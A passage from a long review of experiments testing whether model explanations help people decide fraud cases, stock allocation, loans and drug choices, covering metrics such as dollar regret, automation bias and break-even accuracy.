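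Accuracy moves in the opposite direction, from about 69% to 82%, because there are now more legitimate orders to get right. It also becomes a poor guide to performance, since someone who approved every order would be right 50% of the time in the balanced sample and 85% of the time in the realistic one. The 85% is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition in 2024.

The fraud rate can affect analysts' behaviour as well as the calculated results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. This fits the 2021 results, in which analysts with the score approved about 77% of orders although only half were legitimate.

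### Counting the loss in dollars

A retailer cares about money more than about the number of correct decisions. For the 2024 experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore defined percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. With *v* for the value of an order, it is

regret = [ Σ (*β* + *δλ*)*v* over declined legitimate orders + Σ *αv* over approved frauds ] / [ Σ (1 + *λ*)*v* over all legitimate orders ].

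The four parameters came from sales data and conversations with the analysts:

- *λ* = 3 is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the current order. Customers returned 2.3 times in a year on average, and the researchers wanted a figure for several years.
- *β* = 0.5 is the chance that a declined customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying another way. The data could not settle this, so the researchers treated the two outcomes as equally likely.
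- *δ* = 0.1 is the chance that a declined customer never comes back.
- *α* = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order. It covers the lost goods, the fees, penalties from card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper lists it as −3, as a contribution to revenue, but in this formula it has to count as a positive loss.)

A legitimate $100 order is therefore worth $400, with $100 from the sale and $300 from future business. Declining it costs $80 on average, which is half of the $100 sale plus a tenth of the $300. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300.

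Here are six invented orders, judged by a cautious analyst and a lenient one.

| Order | Truth | Cautious analyst | Loss | Lenient analyst | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Legitimate | Declines | $80 | Approves | $0 |
| $50 | Legitimate | Declines | $40 | Approves | $0 |
| $200 | Legitimate | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| $150 | Legitimate | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| $20 | Fraud | Declines | $0 | Declines | $0 |
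| $100 | Fraud | Declines | $0 | Approves | $300 |

The legitimate orders add up to $500, so perfect decisions would have earned $2,000. The cautious analyst gets four of the six right and has a regret of 120/2,000, or 6%. The lenient analyst gets five right but has a regret of 15%.

In the live system, analysts can also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. The 2021 experiment left out this option, but the 2024 experiment included it. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst takes ten minutes and always reaches the right answer. If the lenient analyst had escalated the $100 fraud, their regret would have been zero.

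### The 2024 experiment

The three analysts came back to review orders they had not seen before, at the real fraud rate of 15%. Each condition now had 500 orders. Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One showed inputs picked at random from the model's full set. The other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the number of cents in the price, the last two digits of the card or whether the amount contained a 4.

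| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | False alarms | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
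| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

No explanation significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but the worst regret, so the choice of metric matters. With LIME on screen, the analysts declined fewer orders, so they rejected fewer honest customers but missed more fraud. Accuracy counts those errors equally, but for orders of the same value, a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a false alarm. The score also raised accuracy, by nearly 6 points over the details alone. This gain was statistically significant, but almost all of it came from fewer false alarms, and regret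 fell by only 0.6 points, well within the noise.

Accuracy with LIME and with the score alone differed by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and regret differed by 2.7 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results do not establish that LIME does harm.

Regret is a noisy measure because a few expensive orders can dominate it. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop from 49.3% caught to 38.7% is about eight frauds. If all orders had the same value, the error rates in the table would give a regret of roughly 9.1% for the score alone and 9.7% for LIME, so most of the reported difference must come from which orders the analysts got wrong. One missed fraud worth ten times the average order would add about 1.8 points to regret. The analysts caught even less fraud with irrelevant facts than with LIME, but their regret was lower,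 presumably because the frauds they missed were for less money.

The same uncertainty limits the negative result. A reduction in regret of about 2 points would be nearly a quarter of the loss, but one or two expensive mistakes could hide it. So the experiment found no evidence of a benefit, but it could not rule out a useful one. To check whether the result depended on their cost estimates, Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of values for every parameter, including a cost of missed fraud from one to six times the order's value. They found no significant difference in regret under any combination.

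### Slower and more confident

The clearest effect of the explanations was on speed. Compared with seeing the score alone, analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with TreeSHAP, 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, and 6 seconds longer with LIME. Only the first two differences were statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.10.

These times appear to include the ten minutes added for each escalation. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save per order, on average, came from the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. For TreeSHAP, about 6 of the 16 extra seconds would come from slightly more escalations, and the other 10 from analysts taking longer over the order itself. Interviews afterwards showed that some analysts had checked the explanations against the transaction data, which they might not have done in live work.

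The analysts also felt more confident. They gave their decisions the top confidence rating 12% of the time with the details alone and 24% of the time with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, which had the worst regret in the table. The TreeSHAP increase was not significant.

Analysts given placebo explanations, which contained random inputs or irrelevant facts, were about as confident as those given the score alone, which suggests that not just any explanation raises confidence. They also rated the quality of the information much lower. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no measurable difference to how well they did the job.

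*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) is a recent study that relies on ratings. In its simulated review, 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two styles of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They rated explanations that traced a path through the activity above plain lists of features. The paper concludes that the system was ready for use in audits, but the ratings support only a preference between the two designs.

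In newer systems, a language model also investigates the case and writes up its reasons. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested such a system on synthetic payments, without analysts, and acknowledges what that leaves unknown. It warns against treating a written rationale as a sign of a good decision, and recommends first comparing the system's verdicts with those of a very simple rule, such as a cut-off on the fraud score. This advice seems sound for human reviewers too, since approving everything would have been more accurate than the analysts were in 2024.

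### Why the apparent benefit disappeared

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2021 results to experimental design, particularly the fraud rate and the metric. Both matter, but they don't seem to explain the whole difference.

Applying the 2021 error rates to a review band with 15% fraud, using the 2024 costs and orders of equal value, gives a regret of 13.8% for the score alone, 12.4% for TreeInterpreter, 11.7% for LIME and 11.5% for TreeSHAP. Regret is still lower with explanations after this change in fraud rate and metric, because in 2021 analysts caught slightly more fraud and raised fewer false alarms with explanations than with the score alone.

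The analysts' performance with the score alone changed most. In 2021 they caught 25.0% of fraud with 19.6% false alarms, and in 2024 they caught 49.3% with 12.0%. The analysts may have behaved differently once the fraud rate matched their expectations, but this calculation can't test that part of Amarasinghe and colleagues' explanation. By 2024 they also had more experience of the experiment and could escalate. The 2021 result may also have been unusually poor by chance, which is quite plausible because the analysts agreed with each other only at chance level.

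Several design choices changed at once between the two experiments, so comparing them can't establish which one made the difference. The 2024 result still deserves more weight because that experiment used more orders, resembled the job more closely, and included placebos that would have exposed a benefit that came merely from having something extra on the screen.

The study has its own weakness, which is the order of the conditions. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each condition to a separate group. They assigned transactions to conditions at random, but every analyst worked first with the transaction details, then with the score added, and then with explanations from one method at a time, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Practice could therefore account for some of the speed that the score seemed to add. The analysts caught less fraud in all five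 conditions with an explanation, real or placebo, than with the score and no explanation, but this could equally be due to tiredness late in the experiment. The researchers suspect that the analysts were faster with random inputs than with TreeSHAP because they had learned by then to ignore explanations.

The three analysts were all the partner organisation had. The statistical models adjusted for differences in their speed and accuracy, but this does not make them representative of the profession.

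### Eight versions of SHAP

The 2021 and 2024 studies compared popular methods without modifying them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) examined a hidden choice within one of those methods.

SHAP weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. Suppose a fraud model scores an order at 500 with no information about it, 560 with only the amount, 540 with only the device, and 620 with both. The amount adds 60 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes after the device, so its weight is the average, 70. The device adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the amount, so its weight is 50. The two weights sum to 120, the full difference between 500 and 620. With more inputs, the method averages over every sequence in which they could be added.

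A model usually can't run with an input missing. To work out the score from the device alone, the software has to fill in values for the other inputs, and there are many defensible ways to choose them. Replacing a $900 price with $0 tests something different from replacing it with the average price, and can produce different weights. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the replacement values. They trained a neural network to produce the weights for each version, so that all eight ran under the same conditions. Every version used the same display, which showed the score, a bar chart of the four largest weights and short automatic reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high".

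In the experiment, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. Each participant saw different versions of the explanation in random order, without knowing which was which, and also saw cases with no explanation. This design removes the problem of fixed stages. Participants decided whether a case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

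The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, all equally likely (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
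| Values drawn together from past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately from past cases (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

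No version reliably improved accuracy, but as in 2024, the results are consistent with a wide range of effects. The best estimate, for joint-marginal, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.74. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 77% and 87% of the time with one. The model itself affected accuracy far more. Participants did much worse on cases where its score was badly wrong, whichever explanation they saw.

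Confidence did depend on the version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out the average-value, conditional and counterfactual versions as clearly raising it. They describe this as a serious risk of automation bias, which means following a computer's advice when it is wrong. The concern is reasonable, but confidence and accuracy are indirect evidence for it. A more direct test would be whether analysts agreed with wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation, and the reported results don't include that comparison. In 2024, higher confidence didn't even lead the analysts to escalate fewer orders.

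### Computed metrics against human judgement

The 2026 audit also tested whether the metrics that researchers compute for explanations can predict how people will respond to them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used five:

- Deletion removes inputs in order of their claimed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain.
- Insertion puts them back and measures how quickly certainty returns.
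- Sensitivity measures how much the weights change after a tiny change to the case.
- Contrastivity measures how much the weights differ between cases on opposite sides of the decision.
- Sparsity measures how far the weight is concentrated on a few inputs.

A case-by-case analysis that allowed for case difficulty and participant experience found no link between better values on any of these metrics and higher ratings for clarity or confidence.

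Of the eight versions, filtered conditional had the best average scores on insertion, contrastivity and sparsity. Replacing missing inputs with zero did best on deletion, and uniform had the lowest sensitivity. Participants found these three versions the least clear. Joint-marginal, which they found the clearest, did not come first on any of the five measures.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that sparser explanations went with lower confidence. This is the most surprising result, since many researchers assume that people prefer explanations with fewer parts. (Their formula gives sparser explanations lower numbers, so the sign is easy to misread, but the conditional version, which raised confidence most, was also the least sparse.) The display may have contributed to this result, because it always showed only the four largest weights. If an explanation puts nearly all its weight on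 one input, the other three bars are close to empty, and a reviewer may feel that something is missing. Changing the number of bars could test this speculation.

The audit undermines the habit of choosing an explanation for its score on a metric and then assuming that users will find it clearer. It would still be a mistake to discard the metrics on this evidence, because deletion and insertion are meant to measure faithfulness, not clarity. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such metrics for debugging, which seems right. We also can't tell from the audit whether the metrics predict better decisions, since no version reliably changed accuracy.

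### What was missing from the job

The 2024 experiment used real cases and the analysts who usually do this work, but it was not a field test. The orders dated from autumn 2019, and the decisions did not affect customers. No senior colleague investigated the orders that the analysts escalated.

In the interviews, Amarasinghe and colleagues learned of other differences between the experiment and live review. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. Live analysts also get frequent guidance from managers about what to prioritise, and their required pace changes around events such as Black Friday, so a fixed formula for regret can't capture their changing goals.

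Feedback was probably the most important thing missing. In live work, analysts hear regularly how they are doing and which cases they got wrong. The three analysts treated the explanations differently. One read them carefully, double-checked them, and expected to get faster as trust grew, while another stopped using explanations that made no sense. With several months of feedback, the careful analyst might learn when the weights point to something useful. All three might also learn that the weights rarely do. The analysts asked for help judging when to rely on explanations, such as a record of how accurate similar ones had been on earlier orders.

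Although the 2026 audit was larger, it was in some ways less like real fraud review. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Four of the five datasets concerned maternal health, income and two kinds of credit, and most participants said they knew little about the subject. Participants could not escalate a case. They got faster as they saw more cases, but no more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment can't show how people would adapt to explanations over a longer period.

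As a practical next step, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest having analysts work with each version for a training period and receive a performance review, then comparing only their later decisions. The study could use recorded orders, and would show whether explanations become useful once analysts have had a chance to learn their value.

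## Explanations in stock allocation and lending

The fraud analysts reviewed old orders, so their decisions did not affect customers. In two other experiments, decisions had consequences outside the study. Employees of a fashion company decided how much stock its shops would receive, and online participants decided which borrowers would get real $10,000 loans. Factors that most simplified tests leave out, such as who had built the model and what determined participants' bonuses, seem to have affected how people used the models and explanations.

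### Two models for allocating stock

Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide which products to send to each shop and in what quantities. The company loses sales when one shop runs out of a handbag that another has too many of. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that recommend these quantities.

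The interpretable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the latest week, and a shop sold 12 of a certain bag last week, 8 the week before and 5 the week before that. The forecast would be 6 + 2.4 + 1 = 9.4. A model like this needs no separate explanation because people can follow the calculation. The uninterpretable model used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales, plus promotions and holidays, and no short rule describes how it arrived at a number. Brown explains in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that allocators made half of the decisions with each model, and that both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgement.

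DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from an uninterpretable model than from an interpretable one, and did better with them, although the two models performed at a similar level. When they overruled the interpretable model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Research on interpretable models had led the researchers to expect that people would accept advice more readily when they could see where it came from.

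The paper's abstract and Brown's article give the direction of these effects but not their size. They also don't describe how the researchers assigned decisions to each model. If the assignment wasn't random, one model could have been given the easier products.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms) to find out why allocators preferred the model they couldn't follow. They drew two mechanisms from the interviews.

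They call one of them overconfident troubleshooting, in which a person rejects an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. In the handbag example, the model recommends nine bags but the allocator expected to send five. She can see that last week's 12 sales pushed the average up, decides that a tour group must have come in, and sends five. She might be right, but her only evidence is the number 12. She could not have analyzed the machine-learning model's recommendation in this way. According to Brown, the allocators often came up with such stories to connect a model's inputs to its output, and then overruled the model because of them.

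The forecast in this example is a weighted average, so its formula shows exactly how it works, and the allocator understands it completely. But she wrongly thinks that knowing how the forecast works tells her why the bags sold. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), which also draws on a field experiment, makes the related argument that people read feature-based explanations as statements about cause and effect, which lets their prior beliefs influence the decision.

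The other mechanism is social proof, people's tendency to follow others when they are unsure what to do. The allocators knew that respected peers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. When they were unsure what would sell, they could rely on the judgement of colleagues with the same knowledge and experience. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this peer involvement combined with the allocators' inability to examine how the model worked.

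### What else differed between the models

The two models differed in several ways at once.

| | Weighted average | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Allocators could follow the calculation | Yes | No |
| Sales history | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Promotions and holidays | Left out | Included |
| Allocators knew that peers had helped build it | Not mentioned by Brown | Yes |

If peers worked only on the machine-learning model, the experiment can't separate their influence from the effect of interpretability. Allocators might also have followed the weighted average if a respected colleague had helped design it. The interviews make both mechanisms plausible but can't measure how much each contributed, and people don't always know why they accepted advice.

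The model's omission of promotions and holidays weakens the case that allocators overruled it out of overconfidence. An allocator who knows that a three-week average ignores next week's holiday has a good reason to change the forecast. But such corrections probably don't explain all the overrides, because Brown reports that overruling the model lowered sales, and mostly sound corrections should have raised them.

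Two models with similar overall accuracy could also differ in uncertain weeks. Suppose the machine-learning model's forecasts are off by 20% in uncertain weeks and 12% in quiet ones, while the weighted average is off by 26% and 6%. If half the weeks are uncertain, both models have an average error of 16%. But the machine-learning model would produce better results in uncertain weeks even if allocators treated the two models identically. Brown's wording suggests that the researchers compared situations in which the models did equally well, which would reduce this problem. A difference in accuracy would also leave the difference in acceptance unexplained.

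The larger limitation for evaluating explanation systems is that the experiment compared two different models, so it did not measure the incremental value of explanations. Tapestry can't use it to determine whether adding a list of SHAP weights to the machine-learning model would help or hurt.

A good experiment would give every allocator recommendations from the machine-learning model. Half would also see the main inputs behind each recommendation, and within each half, the researchers would tell only some allocators that their peers had helped build the model. If overconfident troubleshooting is real, showing the inputs should increase the number of harmful overrides. It would be hard to test the effect of peer involvement with online volunteers, because they have no colleagues whose judgement they already respect.

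### When overruling a model helps

Accepting more recommendations helps only if they are better than what people would have done without them, as they seem to have been at Tapestry. In lending, some evidence suggests that people should question the model more. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

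The difference may lie in what people know that the model doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they had collected and used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs the shop. An officer who visited and saw empty shelves has evidence that the model lacks, whereas the allocator with the tour group has only a guess.

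Neither lending study tested explanations, but together with the Tapestry results, they are a good reason to count helpful and harmful overrides separately. An explanation that prompts ten of each lowers the acceptance rate by as much as one that prompts twenty harmful overrides.

### Choosing not to see an explanation

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also found that officers added less value when their interests differed from the lender's (agency issues). Pay can create such conflicts and can also affect whether people want to see an explanation.

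In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender. An AI had rated one of two borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the borrower rated low risk, or override it and treat both alike. The trial's registration describes a choice between approving one loan and approving both, but Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes one interest-free loan to allocate between the two borrowers. If a participant's response was randomly selected, it alone determined what the real borrowers received.

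Chan varied what participants earned. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, some had a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. The plan that Chan (2025) registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* called for 2,500 people from the online platform Prolific, half on each pay scheme, and varied several other things:

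- Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. A quarter of participants would first choose whether to see the AI's prediction.
- Before choosing, some read a hint that the AI might have used financial factors, and others a hint that it might have used demographics.
- The fullest explanation used SHAP to show how finances, race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating. A second version covered only the finances, and a third only described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk.
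- In one variant, the borrowers' race and gender gave way to an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, which covered an earlier version of the paper. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem reports that the share who avoided the explanation was 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, higher in this group, which implies about 54% compared with 45%.

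The phone-number variant helps to explain why. The gap between the two pay schemes almost disappeared when the explanations were about phone numbers, and it also faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. If participants working for the repayment bonus had only wanted to save time, or had thought that the prediction told them all they needed, they should have skipped the phone-number explanations more often too. Chan takes this pattern as a sign of wilful ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that the rating penalises a borrower for her gender can follow it, hope for the bonus and still feel fair.

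Participants were more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem gives this increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that the share who moved towards equal treatment rose from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three-quarters of those who saw the bias did not move towards equal treatment.

Whether those overrides were improvements depends on the lender's aims. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the profit-maximising one, so a study that measured only repayment would record the overrides as harm from the explanation. A lender that added explanations to catch discrimination would count them as successes.

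Chan also let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating.

Reading the explanation would not always expose the bias, though. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations alone helped people notice unfairness when a model used a protected feature such as gender directly, but not when the bias came through a proxy such as the applicant's university. Participants noticed proxy bias more often when the researchers also told them about the bias or the link between the proxy and the protected feature. US law bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a bank's model is more likely to be biased through proxies than to use race directly,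 as in Chan's explanations. An officer who read every explanation in good faith could therefore miss the bias.

Chan's participants were not professional loan officers, and a dollar is a small incentive. Professionals make such decisions every day and may have to answer to a compliance department, which could lead them to read more explanations or give them stronger reasons to avoid them. The size of the effect may therefore differ at a bank, but loan officers there could still avoid explanations, and an experiment that shows everyone the explanation can't detect this. If an explanation improves decisions by 10 percentage points among those who see it, and only 45% open it, the average gain is 4.5 points, assuming those who skip it would have benefited equally. A field test needs to record who opened the explanation.

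### Explanations that depend on what the user knows

People may also skip an explanation because they don't realise it would help them. In Chan's second experiment, which removed the question of fairness, participants predicted whether a previous borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and stated their price again.

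The new fact makes the explanation more valuable. For example, with invented numbers, suppose that half of such labels are due to the gap and half to something else, and that a participant who doesn't know the new fact believes 30% of the borrowers repay in either case. The participant's best guess is always "default", which is right 70% of the time, so the explanation is worthless without the new fact.

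Now suppose borrowers repay 80% of the time when the label is due to a gap spent studying. Overall, 55% of these borrowers repay, so a participant without the explanation should guess "repaid" and will be right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant can guess "repaid" when the gap caused the label (right 80% of the time) and "default" when it didn't (right 70% of the time). That averages 75%, so the explanation now adds 20 percentage points to accuracy.

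Yet the price participants would pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants failed to see how an explanation would help them combine their own knowledge with the AI's output. If DeStefano and colleagues are right, the allocators at Tapestry made nearly the opposite error by putting too much weight on what they thought they knew.

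Simplified tests can miss this kind of value. A volunteer who sees only the model's inputs has no outside knowledge to combine with the explanation, and neither does a simulated user trained on the same data. Tests with either could show that an explanation adds nothing, even if it would help a loan officer who had asked the applicant about the gap.

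## Explanations in clinical decision support

Doctors, like loan officers, often form their own view of a case before they see an AI's recommendation. A good explanation might lead them to correct a mistaken view or to abandon a correct one. One experiment with medical students measured both effects.

### Explained advice for medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school 15 written cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Students had to choose the right drug from five in each case, although the paper calls these diagnostic decisions. The cases came from a bank of exam questions. GPT-4o, which supplied the advice, chose the right drug in 73.4% of the bank's cases, while the students got 61.7% right in a short test beforehand.

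The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of the advice. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of the students also got a written explanation that used the patient's history and test results to argue for the recommendation.

For each case, students spread 100 percentage points across the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and then spread the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they believed. A student who put 80% on the right drug and 20% on another earned 1.92 yuan, while one who reversed those percentages earned 0.72. Better answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

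Accuracy in this experiment means the percentage a student assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice. A student who went from 60% to 95% would gain 35 points without changing their choice, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more patients would get the right treatment.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
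| All | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| All | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Explanations mattered most when only the student or only the AI was right. In both cases, they made students more likely to side with the AI.

Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, though, rather than from the explanation. According to *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, students who started with the right answer in these cases had given it a probability of about 80%. Wrong advice alone reduced this to 36%, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14 points.

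### Why the explanations misled students

Khanna and colleagues attribute the pattern to fluency. A language model writes its explanation from the same reading of the case that produced its recommendation, so a wrong recommendation can come with as convincing an argument as a correct one. But readers treat a convincing argument as evidence that the recommendation is right.

Their model of this starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a student should hold after hearing advice of known reliability. Let *p* be the student's initial probability for the drug that the AI recommends, and *μ* the AI's accuracy, about 0.73. When the AI is wrong, the model assumes it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs. An explanation multiplies the weight of the advice by a factor *w*, which depends on how persuasive it is. The new belief in the recommended drug is

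*pμw* / (*pμw* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4).

Suppose a student initially thinks the recommended drug has a 30% chance of being correct. With no explanation, *w* is 1 and the recommendation raises that belief to 82%. If an explanation doubles *w*, the belief rises to 90% instead. This helps if the recommendation is right, but if it is wrong, the other four drugs, including the correct one, share 10% instead of 18%.

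Khanna and colleagues also ran this calculation in reverse, to find the AI accuracy that would justify each student's change of belief. With explanations, students behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The researchers emphasise that the first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, but the gap was already 10.9 points without explanations. Explanations added about 4 points when the advice was right and 3 when it was wrong, which fits the idea that they were similarly persuasive in both cases.

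Explanations also made students more certain when the AI was wrong, raising their average certainty from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.2 means equal belief in all five drugs and 1 means complete certainty. A doctor who feels more certain may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

It is less clear that fluency was the cause. The explanations contained real medical information, such as recommended cholesterol levels, and students may have followed a wrong argument because its facts seemed relevant. Testing an equally fluent placebo explanation would help separate the two possibilities.

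### The break-even point

Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *b* the benefit of an explanation when the AI is right and *h* the harm when it is wrong, then

net effect = *ab* − (1 − *a*)*h*,

which is zero when *a* = *h*/(*b* + *h*). With *b* = 6.3 and *h* = 4.9, the net gain at 73.4% accuracy is 3.3 points, and the break-even point is about 44%. The abstract of the earlier version gives effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would mean a net gain of only 1.9 points and a break-even point near 52%. However, the table in that version has the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the later paper, and its stated net gain of 3.2 points doesn't follow from the abstract's figures. The larger effects are therefore probably the right ones.

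This formula also shows how a study's mix of right and wrong advice can decide its headline. Suppose the two effects stay the same and only the share of right advice changes:

| Share of advice that is right | Net effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points |
| 73.4% | +3.3 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 30% | −1.5 points |

A researcher might deliberately make half the advice wrong, to have enough errors to study. In an experiment of this size, an average gain of 0.7 points would be too small to distinguish from zero, and the researcher might conclude that explanations make no difference. If only 30% of the advice were right, the researcher might conclude that they do harm. The 2021 fraud experiment had a similar problem, because half of its orders were fraudulent. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the effects of right and wrong advice separately, so that a hospital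 can weight them by the accuracy of its own AI.

The calculation assumes that *b* and *h* stay constant as accuracy changes, which is unlikely over a wide range. Doctors who see an AI make frequent mistakes may ignore its explanations, which would shrink both effects. A less accurate AI may also fail on different cases, including easy ones where doctors are confident enough to reject its argument.

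Even at a fixed AI accuracy, the effects of explanations varied with the form of the advice. When the AI recommended a single drug, explanations changed students' accuracy by +6.6 points if its first choice was right and −3.1 if it was wrong, which puts the break-even point at 32%. When the advice included probabilities, the effects were +6.0 and −6.6, and the break-even point was 52%. Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students from bad advice, and they suggest that the explanations turned an uncertain recommendation into a convincing story. The version with probabilities also named a second drug, which was sometimes the right one, so a simpler possibility is that these students had more accuracy to lose. Without an explanation, they put 18.2% on the right drug when the AI's first choice was wrong, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single drug. Explanations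 removed about a third of that accuracy in both groups.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the two main effects are independent, the break-even point could plausibly lie between about 27% and 60%. The formula also gives equal weight to a point gained and a point lost. If an error does twice as much harm as a correct decision does good, the break-even point rises to 61%.

### Withholding explanations from skilled doctors

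Explanations could do little to improve the accuracy of students who were right at the start, but could lower it a lot. This could matter for experienced doctors. Suppose a group of doctors starts with the right answer in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 80% of those where it is wrong, and responds to explanations as the students did. Explanations would then lower the doctors' average accuracy by about 1.7 points, even though the students had a net gain with the same AI.

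Khanna and colleagues looked for this pattern by grouping students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers. Accurate but unsure students gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. Inaccurate but confident students had a net gain of 9.9. These comparisons were exploratory and the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

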